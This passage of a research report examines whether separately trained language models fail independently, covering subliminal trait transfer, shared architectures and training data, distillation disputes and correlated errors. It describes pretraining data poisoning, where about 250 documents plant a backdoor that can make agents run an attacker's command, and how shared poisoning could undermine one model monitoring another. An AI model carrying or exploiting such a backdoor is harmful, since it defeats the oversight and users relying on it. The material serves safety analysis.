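A second set of experiments used a more informative kind of distillation. The student wrote a passage and learned to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. Preferences again passed between different models, but pairs with the same base had no consistent advantage. Of 30 pairings of different models, including some from different families, 26 showed clear transfer. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired a stronger preference than it did from a teacher built on its own base.

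The teacher's probabilities are a less hidden channel, since they include one for the animal's name even if the name never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from the 160-million-weight Pythia to the 410-million-weight one. The result still matters for open-weight models because anyone who has a model's weights can compute these probabilities. A developer who uses them to train a separately pretrained student can't count on the different base to prevent traits from transferring.

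The builder also can't judge the risk by testing only the teacher. In these experiments, the teachers learned their preference from invented documents that mentioned the animal's popularity in passing. A teacher trained with the mention near the start of each document preferred bears about as much as one trained with it near the end, but the first teacher's students acquired much less of the preference.

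### Is it an artefact of low-rank training?

Nief and colleagues think the effect in number lists comes from how researchers train the students. Most experiments train only a low-rank adapter, as Harvey did for Tenet. Nief and colleagues varied the adapter's rank, which limits how complex a change the adapter can make. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

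The effect also depended on the text surrounding the question. Qwen's default instructions identify the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba. One student, with an adapter of rank 32, was trained under these instructions on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when tested with the same instructions, but in only 12.9 per cent with no instructions, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. Switching the adapter on only for the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles.

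Tang and colleagues' results partly contradict this. They trained all the weights of a Pythia model and still got transfer, but only with plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. With AdamW, a widely used method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, they got no transfer at any of eight learning rates. They cite two other groups that got transfer while training all the weights, one of which used far more data. Tang and colleagues' student models also had no system instructions or chat markers, which Nief and colleagues had found essential in Qwen.

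Traits can pass from teacher to student without low-rank adapters, though adapters seem to make the transfer much easier to produce. This is little reassurance for small builders, who mostly train adapters. The dependence on context is more reassuring where it holds, but it also means a builder could test a student under one set of instructions and miss a preference that appears under another.

### A model that showed almost no effect

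In September 2026, van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with open-weight models. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and found a weaker one in Google's Gemma 3 4B. They found almost none in Mistral's Ministral 8B, even though teacher and student were copies of the same model, so a shared base does not guarantee transfer.

Where the effect occurred, it could be very large. After training on numbers from a Qwen teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the student mentioned Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. Preferences also passed through lists of chess moves, though less strongly than through numbers. For some animals the effect was reversed, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers that favoured them.

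It is too early to call Ministral immune to subliminal learning. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained every student with an adapter of rank 8, but Nief and colleagues had found that some preferences pass only at higher ranks. Nief and colleagues also saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1 8B, but Hadley and Gultepe later got students of that model to name the target animal almost every time, using different training settings.

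A test can also miss transfer if it measures the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's outputs changed a student's preferences for 30 related answers, such as colours or cities. When the teacher liked emerald, the probability of "green" could rise by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. Each student shared a base model with its teacher, and one of the five model families was represented by an older Mistral model.

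### Relatedness as a matter of degree

Tests of a model's ancestry give a yes or a no, but susceptibility to this channel varies continuously. Traits pass most readily between copies of one model, less readily between Pythia models that share an initialisation, and usually very little between models with separate initialisations. Two derivatives of one base model are probably almost as susceptible as copies, unless their makers have trained them much further. Tang and colleagues found strong transfer between versions of one model saved at different points late in pretraining, though they did not test finished derivatives.

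Related models can pass on traits this way only when one learns from another's outputs. Builders often use one model to write training examples for another. If both come from the same base, a disposition that arose in one derivative could spread to others through data that looks harmless, making the derivatives more alike than expected from their separate fine-tuning. Such pairings are likely because so many new derivatives are built on Qwen, although Qwen models of different sizes come from different pretraining runs, so two Qwen derivatives don't always share a base.

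A builder can reduce the risk by using a teacher from a different base. Tang and colleagues' evidence supports this well for number lists. In 70 of 72 Pythia comparisons that held the teacher fixed, a student from the teacher's own base acquired a stronger preference throughout training than a student from a different base. The precaution is less reliable when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, and perhaps also when it learns from ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences crossed model families through filtered text, where a filter can miss more meaning than it can in number lists.

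It is uncertain how far this applies to dangerous dispositions. Most of Tang and colleagues' detailed experiments used a model with 160 million weights, thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3, and the traits were preferences for animals, trees and colours. Cloud and colleagues passed misalignment from a teacher to a student, but Tang and colleagues did not test whether it could pass between separately pretrained models. A tendency to deceive might be harder to transmit than a preference for dogs because it involves more of a model's behaviour, or easier because it leaves more traces in the outputs.

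## Inkling and the ingredients that separately trained models share

A developer who pretrains a model from random weights starts a new lineage but rarely creates all the other ingredients. The architecture usually follows a published design, much of the training text comes from a public archive of the web, and the first post-training examples may come from another company's model. Two models with unrelated weights can share all three.

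Inkling is a useful case because its developer discloses some of what it borrowed from other models. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released the model in July 2026. The company trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026), so an ancestry test should find it unrelated to any earlier model. But the company took much of the design from DeepSeek-V3 and began post-training with examples generated by open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5.

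### A borrowed architecture

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens, so that "it" can pick up information from the noun it refers to. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

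In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers have many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have far more weights than it uses for any one token. Inkling has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion per token, or about 4 per cent. DeepSeek-V3's router selects 8 of 256 experts, and another "shared" expert processes every token. Inkling's router selects 6 of 256, and Inkling has two shared experts.

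Both models also use the same method to stop the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. The router gives every expert a score and adds a small correction before choosing. If an overused expert scores 0.50 with a correction of −0.03, its corrected score is 0.47, so it ranks below an underused expert that scores 0.48 with no correction. Earlier designs usually balanced the load by adding a penalty to the training objective, which could make the model slightly worse at predicting text.

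Other parts of Inkling are less common. Most designs add the shared experts' output in full, but LMSYS (2026) explains that Inkling weights shared and chosen experts as one group, so a high score for one reduces the influence of the rest. Inkling's attention differs more from the usual design. Raschka, who compares the architectures of open models, notes that in 55 of Inkling's 66 layers a token can draw only on a window of 512 tokens. In the other 11 it can draw on the whole text, but the model has no explicit measure of distance beyond 1,024 tokens. Every layer also has small extra components that mix information between neighbouring tokens.

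As Raschka points out, Thinking Machines has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the extra components, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they change Inkling's behaviour. They may matter most for long documents, for instance where an answer depends on the order of two distant clauses in a contract.

Other separately pretrained models have similar designs. Moonshot based Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3's architecture. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an American model with the same type of router score as Inkling and a similar mixture of local and global attention.

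Sharing an architecture is probably the least worrying of these connections. An untrained network has no false beliefs about medicine and no tendency to flatter, so developers who use the same design do not inherit such flaws from it. They may share its structural limits, such as difficulty with very long texts, and they are also likely to share software. LMSYS, which develops SGLang, a program for running models, found that each of Inkling's three main architectural changes broke an assumption that standard software relies on. Developers who keep to the common design avoid the work of adapting that software, but a bug in one popular program could then affect many models at once, whatever their weights.

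### Text from the same archive

Much of the text in pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies billions of web pages and publishes the copies for free. The raw archive is full of menus, advertisements, duplicates and spam, so developers extract the readable text, remove repeated pages and discard text that scores poorly on their quality filters.

Some groups publish filtered Common Crawl text for others to use. Hugging Face's FineWeb, from 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. DCLM, a research project from the same year, filtered a pool of 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text down to a training set of about 4 trillion. Developers who train on the same dataset start with the same pages.

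The overlap between two filtered collections depends on the filters. Suppose two developers each keep a tenth of the archive. If their filters select pages independently, a tenth of each collection will also be in the other. If the filters rate pages nearly the same way, the collections will be nearly identical.

The filters can depend on existing language models. To make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller collection of educational pages, Hugging Face had a Llama 3 model rate a sample of pages and trained a filter to imitate the ratings. DCLM's filter favours pages that resemble good answers to questions, and some of the example answers it was trained on were written by GPT-4. In both cases, an existing model influences which human-written text a new model is trained on, though the filter adds no model-written text.

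Counting shared pages can also understate how much two collections have in common. A popular misconception appears on thousands of websites, so a model could learn it equally well from either of two collections that share no pages. Collections can share gaps too. If hardly anyone has written online in Wolof about a rare disease, no filter can supply the missing text.

Outsiders cannot make this comparison for Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists public sources, data acquired from third parties, and generated or altered data, but names no collection. Because Inkling was trained on so much public web text, it probably shares a good deal of it with rival models. The company may also have bought or made data that nobody else has, and the amount would greatly affect how independent Inkling is of those models.

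### A few hundred poisoned documents

Shared training text is a bigger problem if somebody has tampered with it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested how many malicious documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining. About 250 were enough at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The documents made up as little as 0.00016 per cent of the training data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*.

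If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as the training data grows, adding more clean text does not make the attack harder. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training text, which would make larger models safer because one per cent of a trillion tokens is a lot to write and publish.

The researchers did not study several developers drawing on one archive, but their result suggests that if the same 250 documents reached two pretraining runs, both models could acquire the same backdoor and respond to the same trigger. An operator who had chosen one model to monitor the other because their weights were unrelated would then get no benefit from that difference.

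Separate filtering would make it less likely that every model has the backdoor. Suppose, with invented figures, that each filter has a 20 per cent chance of letting through enough of the documents to plant it. If three developers filter the archive independently, the chance that all three models have the backdoor is 0.8 per cent. If all three download the same filtered collection, it is 20 per cent. As with other kinds of independence, separate filters also raise the chance that at least one model is affected, in this case from 20 per cent to about 49 per cent.

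Anthropic describes the study's backdoors as simple and the behaviour they triggered as low-stakes, and a more complicated disposition might need more documents. Another limit is that Inkling has 75 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. But the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining made agents run an attacker's command, so the danger is not limited to low-stakes behaviour.

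### Answers from other models

Developers also train models on other models' answers, usually after discarding the answers that fail some check. The trained model can pick up the other model's method and format, along with any mistakes the check missed.

Thinking Machines used such data for Inkling's first round of post-training. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places it in the final training phase, which is true only in that post-training follows pretraining. The company says it used the examples to start post-training and that they took a small fraction of the computing. Most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

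The first examples can have a large influence even if they account for a small share of the computing. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already gives some of the time, and they affect which answers those are. Naseh and colleagues needed only ten censored answers to pass on R1's censorship about Taiwan.

Inkling's test results nevertheless suggest that it did not simply adopt Kimi's dispositions. The table compares it with Kimi K2.5 and with a preview of Inkling-Small, a model with 276 billion weights. Thinking Machines changed the pretraining data and recipe for the smaller model but gave both Inkling models the same kind of post-training.

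| Test, score in per cent | Inkling | Inkling-Small | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial requests about weapons and violence (FORTRESS) | 78.0 | 75.6 | 54.1 |
| Harmless requests that resemble them (FORTRESS) | 95.9 | 94.1 | 98.3 |
| Plainly harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 98.6 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 43.9 | 20.9 | 36.9 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 87.2 | 88.3 | 87.9 |

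Higher scores are better on every test, including the one with harmless requests, where a model scores higher by answering. The two Inkling models handle harmful requests similarly, and both score far above Kimi on the adversarial ones. Their scores on short factual questions are far apart, probably because the smaller model can store fewer facts and learned from different data. These results fit the evidence from derivatives that post-training largely determines what a model refuses and pretraining largely determines what it knows. All three models have nearly equal science scores, but that doesn't show whether they miss the same questions.

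Thinking Machines also trained Inkling to answer directly on subjects that other models censor. Cognition, which makes coding agents, tested it and found that it strongly resisted censorship.

Some of Inkling's training signals drew on sources other than AI models. The company rewarded the model's forecasts according to how real events had turned out. For factual answers, it used an automated grader that searched the web to check each claim instead of relying only on its own knowledge. False information on a website can still mislead such a grader, but the grader is less likely to share Inkling's mistakes.

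When two developers use the same teacher, their models become related through it. Suppose that a teacher has a 5 per cent chance of some flaw, and that each student picks up the flaw 30 per cent of the time if the teacher has it and never otherwise. Each student then has a 1.5 per cent chance of being flawed, and the chance that both are is

0.05 × 0.3² = 0.0045, or 0.45 per cent.

Two independent models with the same individual risk would have a joint risk of 0.0225 per cent, a twentieth of the students' joint risk. The correlation between the students is 0.29, so by Clemen and Winkler's formula they count as about 1.6 independent models. The correlation was 0.79 in the earlier example, where derivatives kept a base's flaw 80 per cent of the time. A common teacher therefore correlates models' flaws as a common ancestor does, but more weakly, and no comparison of the models' weights would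 reveal the connection.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Thinking Machines named one of its teacher models. Other developers may have reasons not to name theirs. The most prominent dispute concerns Kimi K3, the base model for Harvey's Tenet.

In February 2026, five months before K3 came out, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot because details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff there.

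Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 publicly available on 1 July, and Moonshot launched K3 about two weeks later. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) reports.

In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several AI experts called the accusation political or reckless and said the government had not justified it. They also pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the timing, since the company would have had to train a new frontier model in 15 days. China's Commerce Ministry also denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation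 is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

Xian's argument makes it very unlikely that answers collected after Fable's public release shaped K3's pretraining. It is weaker against their use in post-training, which can be quick. The Allen Institute post-trained Olmo 3 in about nine days, although K3 is about ninety times larger. The argument also doesn't rule out that K3 learned from earlier Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for months.

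In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI gave more detail in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They assert that Moonshot extracted significant Fable data to train K3, and GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2. Their list of American models that Moonshot allegedly distilled has 18 entries, but the passage on Moonshot includes no logs or sample answers that outsiders could check. The passage on DeepSeek also has inconsistent dates. It includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, seven months after R1.

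Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, mentions a distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model in its introduction but does not name the company there. The public evidence therefore makes it plausible that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, and rather likely that it trained on those of older Claude models, but does not show how much Fable contributed to K3.

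A test of K3's hacking skills does little to settle this. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government institutes found K3 significantly behind other frontier models at hacking. But Fable has safeguards that limit its help with harmful hacking, so a student trained on its answers might not have learned those skills.

Copyright is a legal question and doesn't affect how independent models are from one another. Thinking Machines used Kimi's openly published weights, but any mistakes it copied are as real as those a company might copy through fraudulent accounts. If the agencies are right about Kimi K2, some of Inkling's first post-training examples could even carry traces of GPT-4o, passed on through Kimi K2.

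Anthropic's September report also accuses Moonshot of passing customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as Kimi's, which distillation alone would not involve. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Anthropic observed Moonshot for ten days and concluded that it had done this with nearly 300,000 requests. Moonshot declined to comment. If this is true, a company that paid Moonshot for Kimi to check Claude's work may sometimes have had Claude checking its own work. Open weights offer a remedy, because a company that runs the downloaded model on its own machines knows which model is answering.

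### Whether models converge anyway

Some researchers think that capable models will become more alike even without common ingredients. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola propose that models trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same internal representation of the world. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Text and photographs record the same world, they argue, so a model that predicts either well enough has to capture how that world is organised.

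To measure this, the researchers gave the same items to two models and found each item's nearest neighbours in each model's internal representation. If a picture of a harbour, or its caption, has the same ten nearest neighbours in both models, the overlap for that item is complete. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, although the two kinds had learned from different material. But the highest overlap was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether that is a lot.

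Later work supports parts of the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris translated one model's text representations into another's without matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the two had nothing in common. However, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly by chance. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still tended to agree on which items are close neighbours.

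Convergence of this kind would not necessarily be bad for safety, since two models that both represent the world accurately will agree on correct answers. Deliberate attacks are a greater concern than shared mistakes, because they seem to carry over more easily between models that represent inputs in similar ways.

Models with similar representations can also behave very differently. Two models can relate Taiwan to the same subjects, yet one may discuss it while the other refuses. R1 and Perplexity's R1 1776 differ in this way even though they share a base.

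The evidence that training data changes behaviour is strong, including the poisoning study and the different effects of random rewards on two versions of one OLMo model. The evidence on architecture is much weaker, because developers usually change the design, the data and the post-training together. Raschka's comparison of Inkling with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which uses nearly as many weights per token, has this problem. Inkling scores higher on following instructions and short factual questions, and GLM-5.2 scores higher on hard reasoning and coding, but any of the differences between the two models could explain these results.

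A developer who wants a new model to fail differently from existing ones should therefore probably put more effort into finding different training text and teacher models than into redesigning the network. Developers disclose these ingredients least, so a buyer comparing two separately pretrained models usually has to judge how independent they are by comparing their mistakes.

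## Whether separately trained models fail separately

The simplest way to compare two models' mistakes is to give both the same questions and count the questions both get wrong. The hard part is deciding how much overlap to expect from two models that have nothing in common.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and each gets 30 wrong. If their mistakes were independent, on average both would be right on 49 questions (0.7 × 0.7 × 100) and both wrong on 9 (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). They would therefore be right together or wrong together on an average of 58 questions by chance alone.

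Now suppose that both are actually right on 55 questions and both wrong on 15, with only one of them wrong on the other 30. They agree on 70 questions, 12 more than expected. Error consistency, a measure from research on image classifiers, divides this excess by the largest excess possible:

(0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29.

A score of 0 means the models overlap no more than independent ones would, and a score of 1 means they always fail together.

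Two models can both be wrong and still give different answers, which would alert anyone comparing them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) therefore counts different wrong answers as disagreement. If the models chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong, they gave identical answers on 65 of the 100 questions. Independent models that picked wrong options at random would match on 52, which is 49 shared correct answers plus a third of the 9 shared errors. The corrected score is (0.65 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.27. The paper's full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

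### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used a simpler measure, which is how often two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong. In the example, they do so on 10 of the 15 shared errors, or 67 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Kim and colleagues calculated this measure for two public leaderboards, in effect running a large test of the component-sharing hypothesis that Bommasani and colleagues had tried on small classifiers.

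One leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, covered 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, against 13 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 open and closed models and 14,042 questions with four options, and the average was 60 per cent, against 33 per cent by chance.

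Kim and colleagues then estimated how the figure changes with what two models have in common, holding the other recorded features constant.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face, percentage points | Helm, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not recorded |
| Difference in size larger by one standard deviation | −2.2 | not recorded |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

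The architecture effect probably partly reflects shared ancestry, since many models on the Hugging Face list are derived from others. But two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures still gave the same wrong answer on about 40 per cent of the questions they both missed. Most of the overlap therefore comes from something other than a shared company or architecture.

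Some of the agreement between models' wrong answers may come from the questions. A well-written test has wrong options that tempt anyone who half knows the subject, so models that err would agree more often than if they chose at random. A faulty answer key would also make two good models look as if they shared a mistake when both were right. This could partly explain why more accurate models share more errors, since the errors that strong models still make are more likely to be on such questions. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

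Comparing models' mistakes can reveal connections that companies haven't disclosed. Two Llama models, one of them a version that handles images, gave the same wrong answer to 97 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, as one would expect. The figure was 99.87 per cent for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An ancestry test that compares weights could not have detected this, because it needs access to both models' weights.

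In a simulated job market, the same researchers had 20 models rate 60 résumés. Twenty firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the excess may not all be error.

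To test how similarity affects AI judges, Goel and colleagues had nine open-weight models mark other models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. A Qwen judge with 72 billion weights passed 71 per cent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company does not remove this bias if the two models make similar mistakes.

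### Similar writing and similar mistakes

Before relying on a pair of models, a developer wants to predict how much their failures will overlap. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from the models' ordinary writing. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used a compression program to compare the answers.

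Compression shortens a text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with the same patterns take up less space together than separately. If one answer compresses to 400 bytes, another to 500, and the two joined together to 700, the distance between them is

(700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6.

The raw distance also reflects how often each character appears. To remove that influence, Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters in every answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts did not explain. This step was essential because, without it, pairs that were further apart shared slightly more failures.

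They then tested the models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. To measure shared error between two models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. In the worked example, this happened in 10 of 45 cases, or 0.22, compared with 0.06 expected by chance, which gives a corrected score of 0.17. For real questions, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was.

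The average corrected score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the 20% of pairs with the least similar writing. Differences in meaning, which most earlier work had measured, did not help predict the score. It was 0.141 at one end of that scale and 0.139 at the other.

However, writing patterns only modestly predict which models share errors. After controls for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared error averaged −0.22. It was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. Tieman and Markou grouped the pairs by writing and did not compare lineages, so the fall from 0.167 to 0.086 does not measure how much a separate pretraining run helps. They have also not yet tested whether a system built from distant models is more reliable. Still, the method needs only a model's answers, so a buyer could use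 it on closed models too.

### Copies of one model and models from different developers

The most direct comparison is *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which tested four open-weight models of similar size from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and the Chinese developer of GLM-4. Each model chose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. The researchers measured how strongly errors correlated between runs of the same model, which differ only in random sampling, and between runs of different models.

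Errors correlated at 0.68 within a model and 0.40 between models, so separate pretraining helped. But by Clemen and Winkler's formula, ten separately trained models would still count as only 2.2 independent forecasters at those correlations, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of one model.

Random sampling makes the models look more independent than they are. Two copies of the same model correlate at only 0.68, so two different models could hardly reach 1 even if they had the same weaknesses. Dividing the correlation between different models, 0.40, by 0.68 gives 0.59, a rough estimate of the correlation between their stable tendencies. But both 0.40 and 0.59 may be unusually high, because the questions are about popular misconceptions, where models trained on web text are likely to go wrong together.

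The researchers also ran simulated prediction markets, in which copies of one Llama model bet on the answers. A single copy was right 70.2 per cent of the time, and markets of 5 to 40 copies were right between 66.0 and 69.6 per cent, so adding copies did not improve accuracy.

Begin and colleagues blame preference training, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 models, this stage raised the correlation between copies of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion weights and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. These increases show that preference training makes a model repeat itself more consistently, but not that it makes the model more like another company's.

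There are also easy ways to lower the correlation that do little good. Sampling the Llama model with high randomness cut the correlation between copies to 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 70 to 62 per cent. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without an apparent loss of accuracy. Mixing in a second model family lowered it only slightly more. Assigning roles takes almost no effort, but all ten copies still have the same weights, so an attacker's exploit or a hidden backdoor might work on every one of them.

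### Shared errors in forecasts

Closed models from three leading companies also make correlated errors when they predict events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. With correlations this high, the three models would count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

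Some of the events happened before the models' training ended, so the models might have remembered the outcomes. Spiro removed the 27 per cent of questions on which all three models were very confident and right. The average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

Spiro concludes that the models work like a single oracle with some noise. The correlations between their errors are weaker evidence for this than they look, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose every event has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and two forecasters estimate that chance with unrelated errors of about 10 percentage points. When an event happens, both forecasts are about 70 points too low, and when it doesn't, both are about 30 points too high. The measured errors therefore correlate at about 0.95, even though the forecasters' errors in estimating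 the chance are unrelated.

Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors correlated at 0.1 to 0.3 in other research. The comparison would be much stronger if the forecasters had answered the same questions as the models.

All three models overestimated the likelihood of events, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared fault. The correlations don't capture this bias because they measure only how errors vary around each model's own average. People's forecasts from before ChatGPT had a similar pattern of bias across five subject areas, which suggests that the models learned it from human writing, though five areas are too few to be sure.

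### The dispute over baselines

Difficulty causes the same problem in ordinary tests. In the worked example, suppose 40 of the 100 questions are so easy that neither model gets them wrong, while on the other 60 each model is independently wrong half the time. Each model then makes 30 errors, and both are wrong on 60 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15 questions. This is the same overlap that gave an error consistency of 0.29, even though the models' errors on any given question are unrelated.

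Jo and colleagues built this possibility into the baseline with a method from educational testing. It estimates the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d measures how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method also allows for tempting wrong answers. Any correlation left over is what ability and difficulty cannot explain. On both of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, it was far smaller than earlier methods suggested, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

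A more flexible baseline isn't necessarily better. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of answers, leaving no correlation to find. They also tested the method on models they knew were alike, 40 random forest classifiers trained to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Analysed alone, the 40 seemed independent, because the method attributed their shared mistakes to the difficulty of the cases. The correlation appeared only after the researchers added classifiers of other types that got some of those cases right.

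For Helm, they conclude that nobody can yet tell whether the models are nearly independent once question difficulty is taken into account, or so alike that their shared weaknesses look like question difficulty. The Hugging Face results are clearer. The models formed two clusters that lined up with their developers and model families, but not with their overall accuracy or their strengths in different subjects.

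The objection therefore doesn't undermine the finding that related models share more errors than unrelated ones. Begin and colleagues' results also support this finding. The copies and the different models they tested faced the same kind of questions, so difficulty would have raised both correlations and cannot easily explain the gap between 0.68 and 0.40. Nor can it easily explain Tieman and Markou's contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs, since every pair took the same tests.

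A high correlation between different developers' models does not prove that the models have something in common beyond ability. The claim that models grow more alike as they improve is also less certain, at least until someone tests it against a baseline that accounts for difficulty.

Whether to count shared errors caused by hard questions depends on the decision being made. In the worked example, the second model misses 15 of the first model's 30 errors, and an operator who relies on it as a check gets the same protection whatever the reason. But someone deciding whether to pay for another pretraining run needs to know the reason. Different training data would help if the errors come from a gap in the data, but if the questions are too hard for models of that ability, a new model of the same ability will fail on them too.

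Cohen and colleagues calculate how much data this can take in a simple case. If a group makes up one person in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand people misses it entirely about 37 per cent of the time, and every model trained on that sample may then fail on the group's members. Reducing the chance of missing the group to 1 per cent takes about 4.6 times as much data.

### Sameness in open-ended writing

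Researchers who study creative answers also disagree about baselines. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that when 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, their answers fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. It also reported that different models gave very similar answers across many prompts.

To judge what counted as similar, Jiang and colleagues compared these answers with answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two answers to the same prompt will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas still passed the original threshold for similarity. Answers in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so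 the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. Without human answers to the same prompts, it is hard to say whether the remaining similarity is high.

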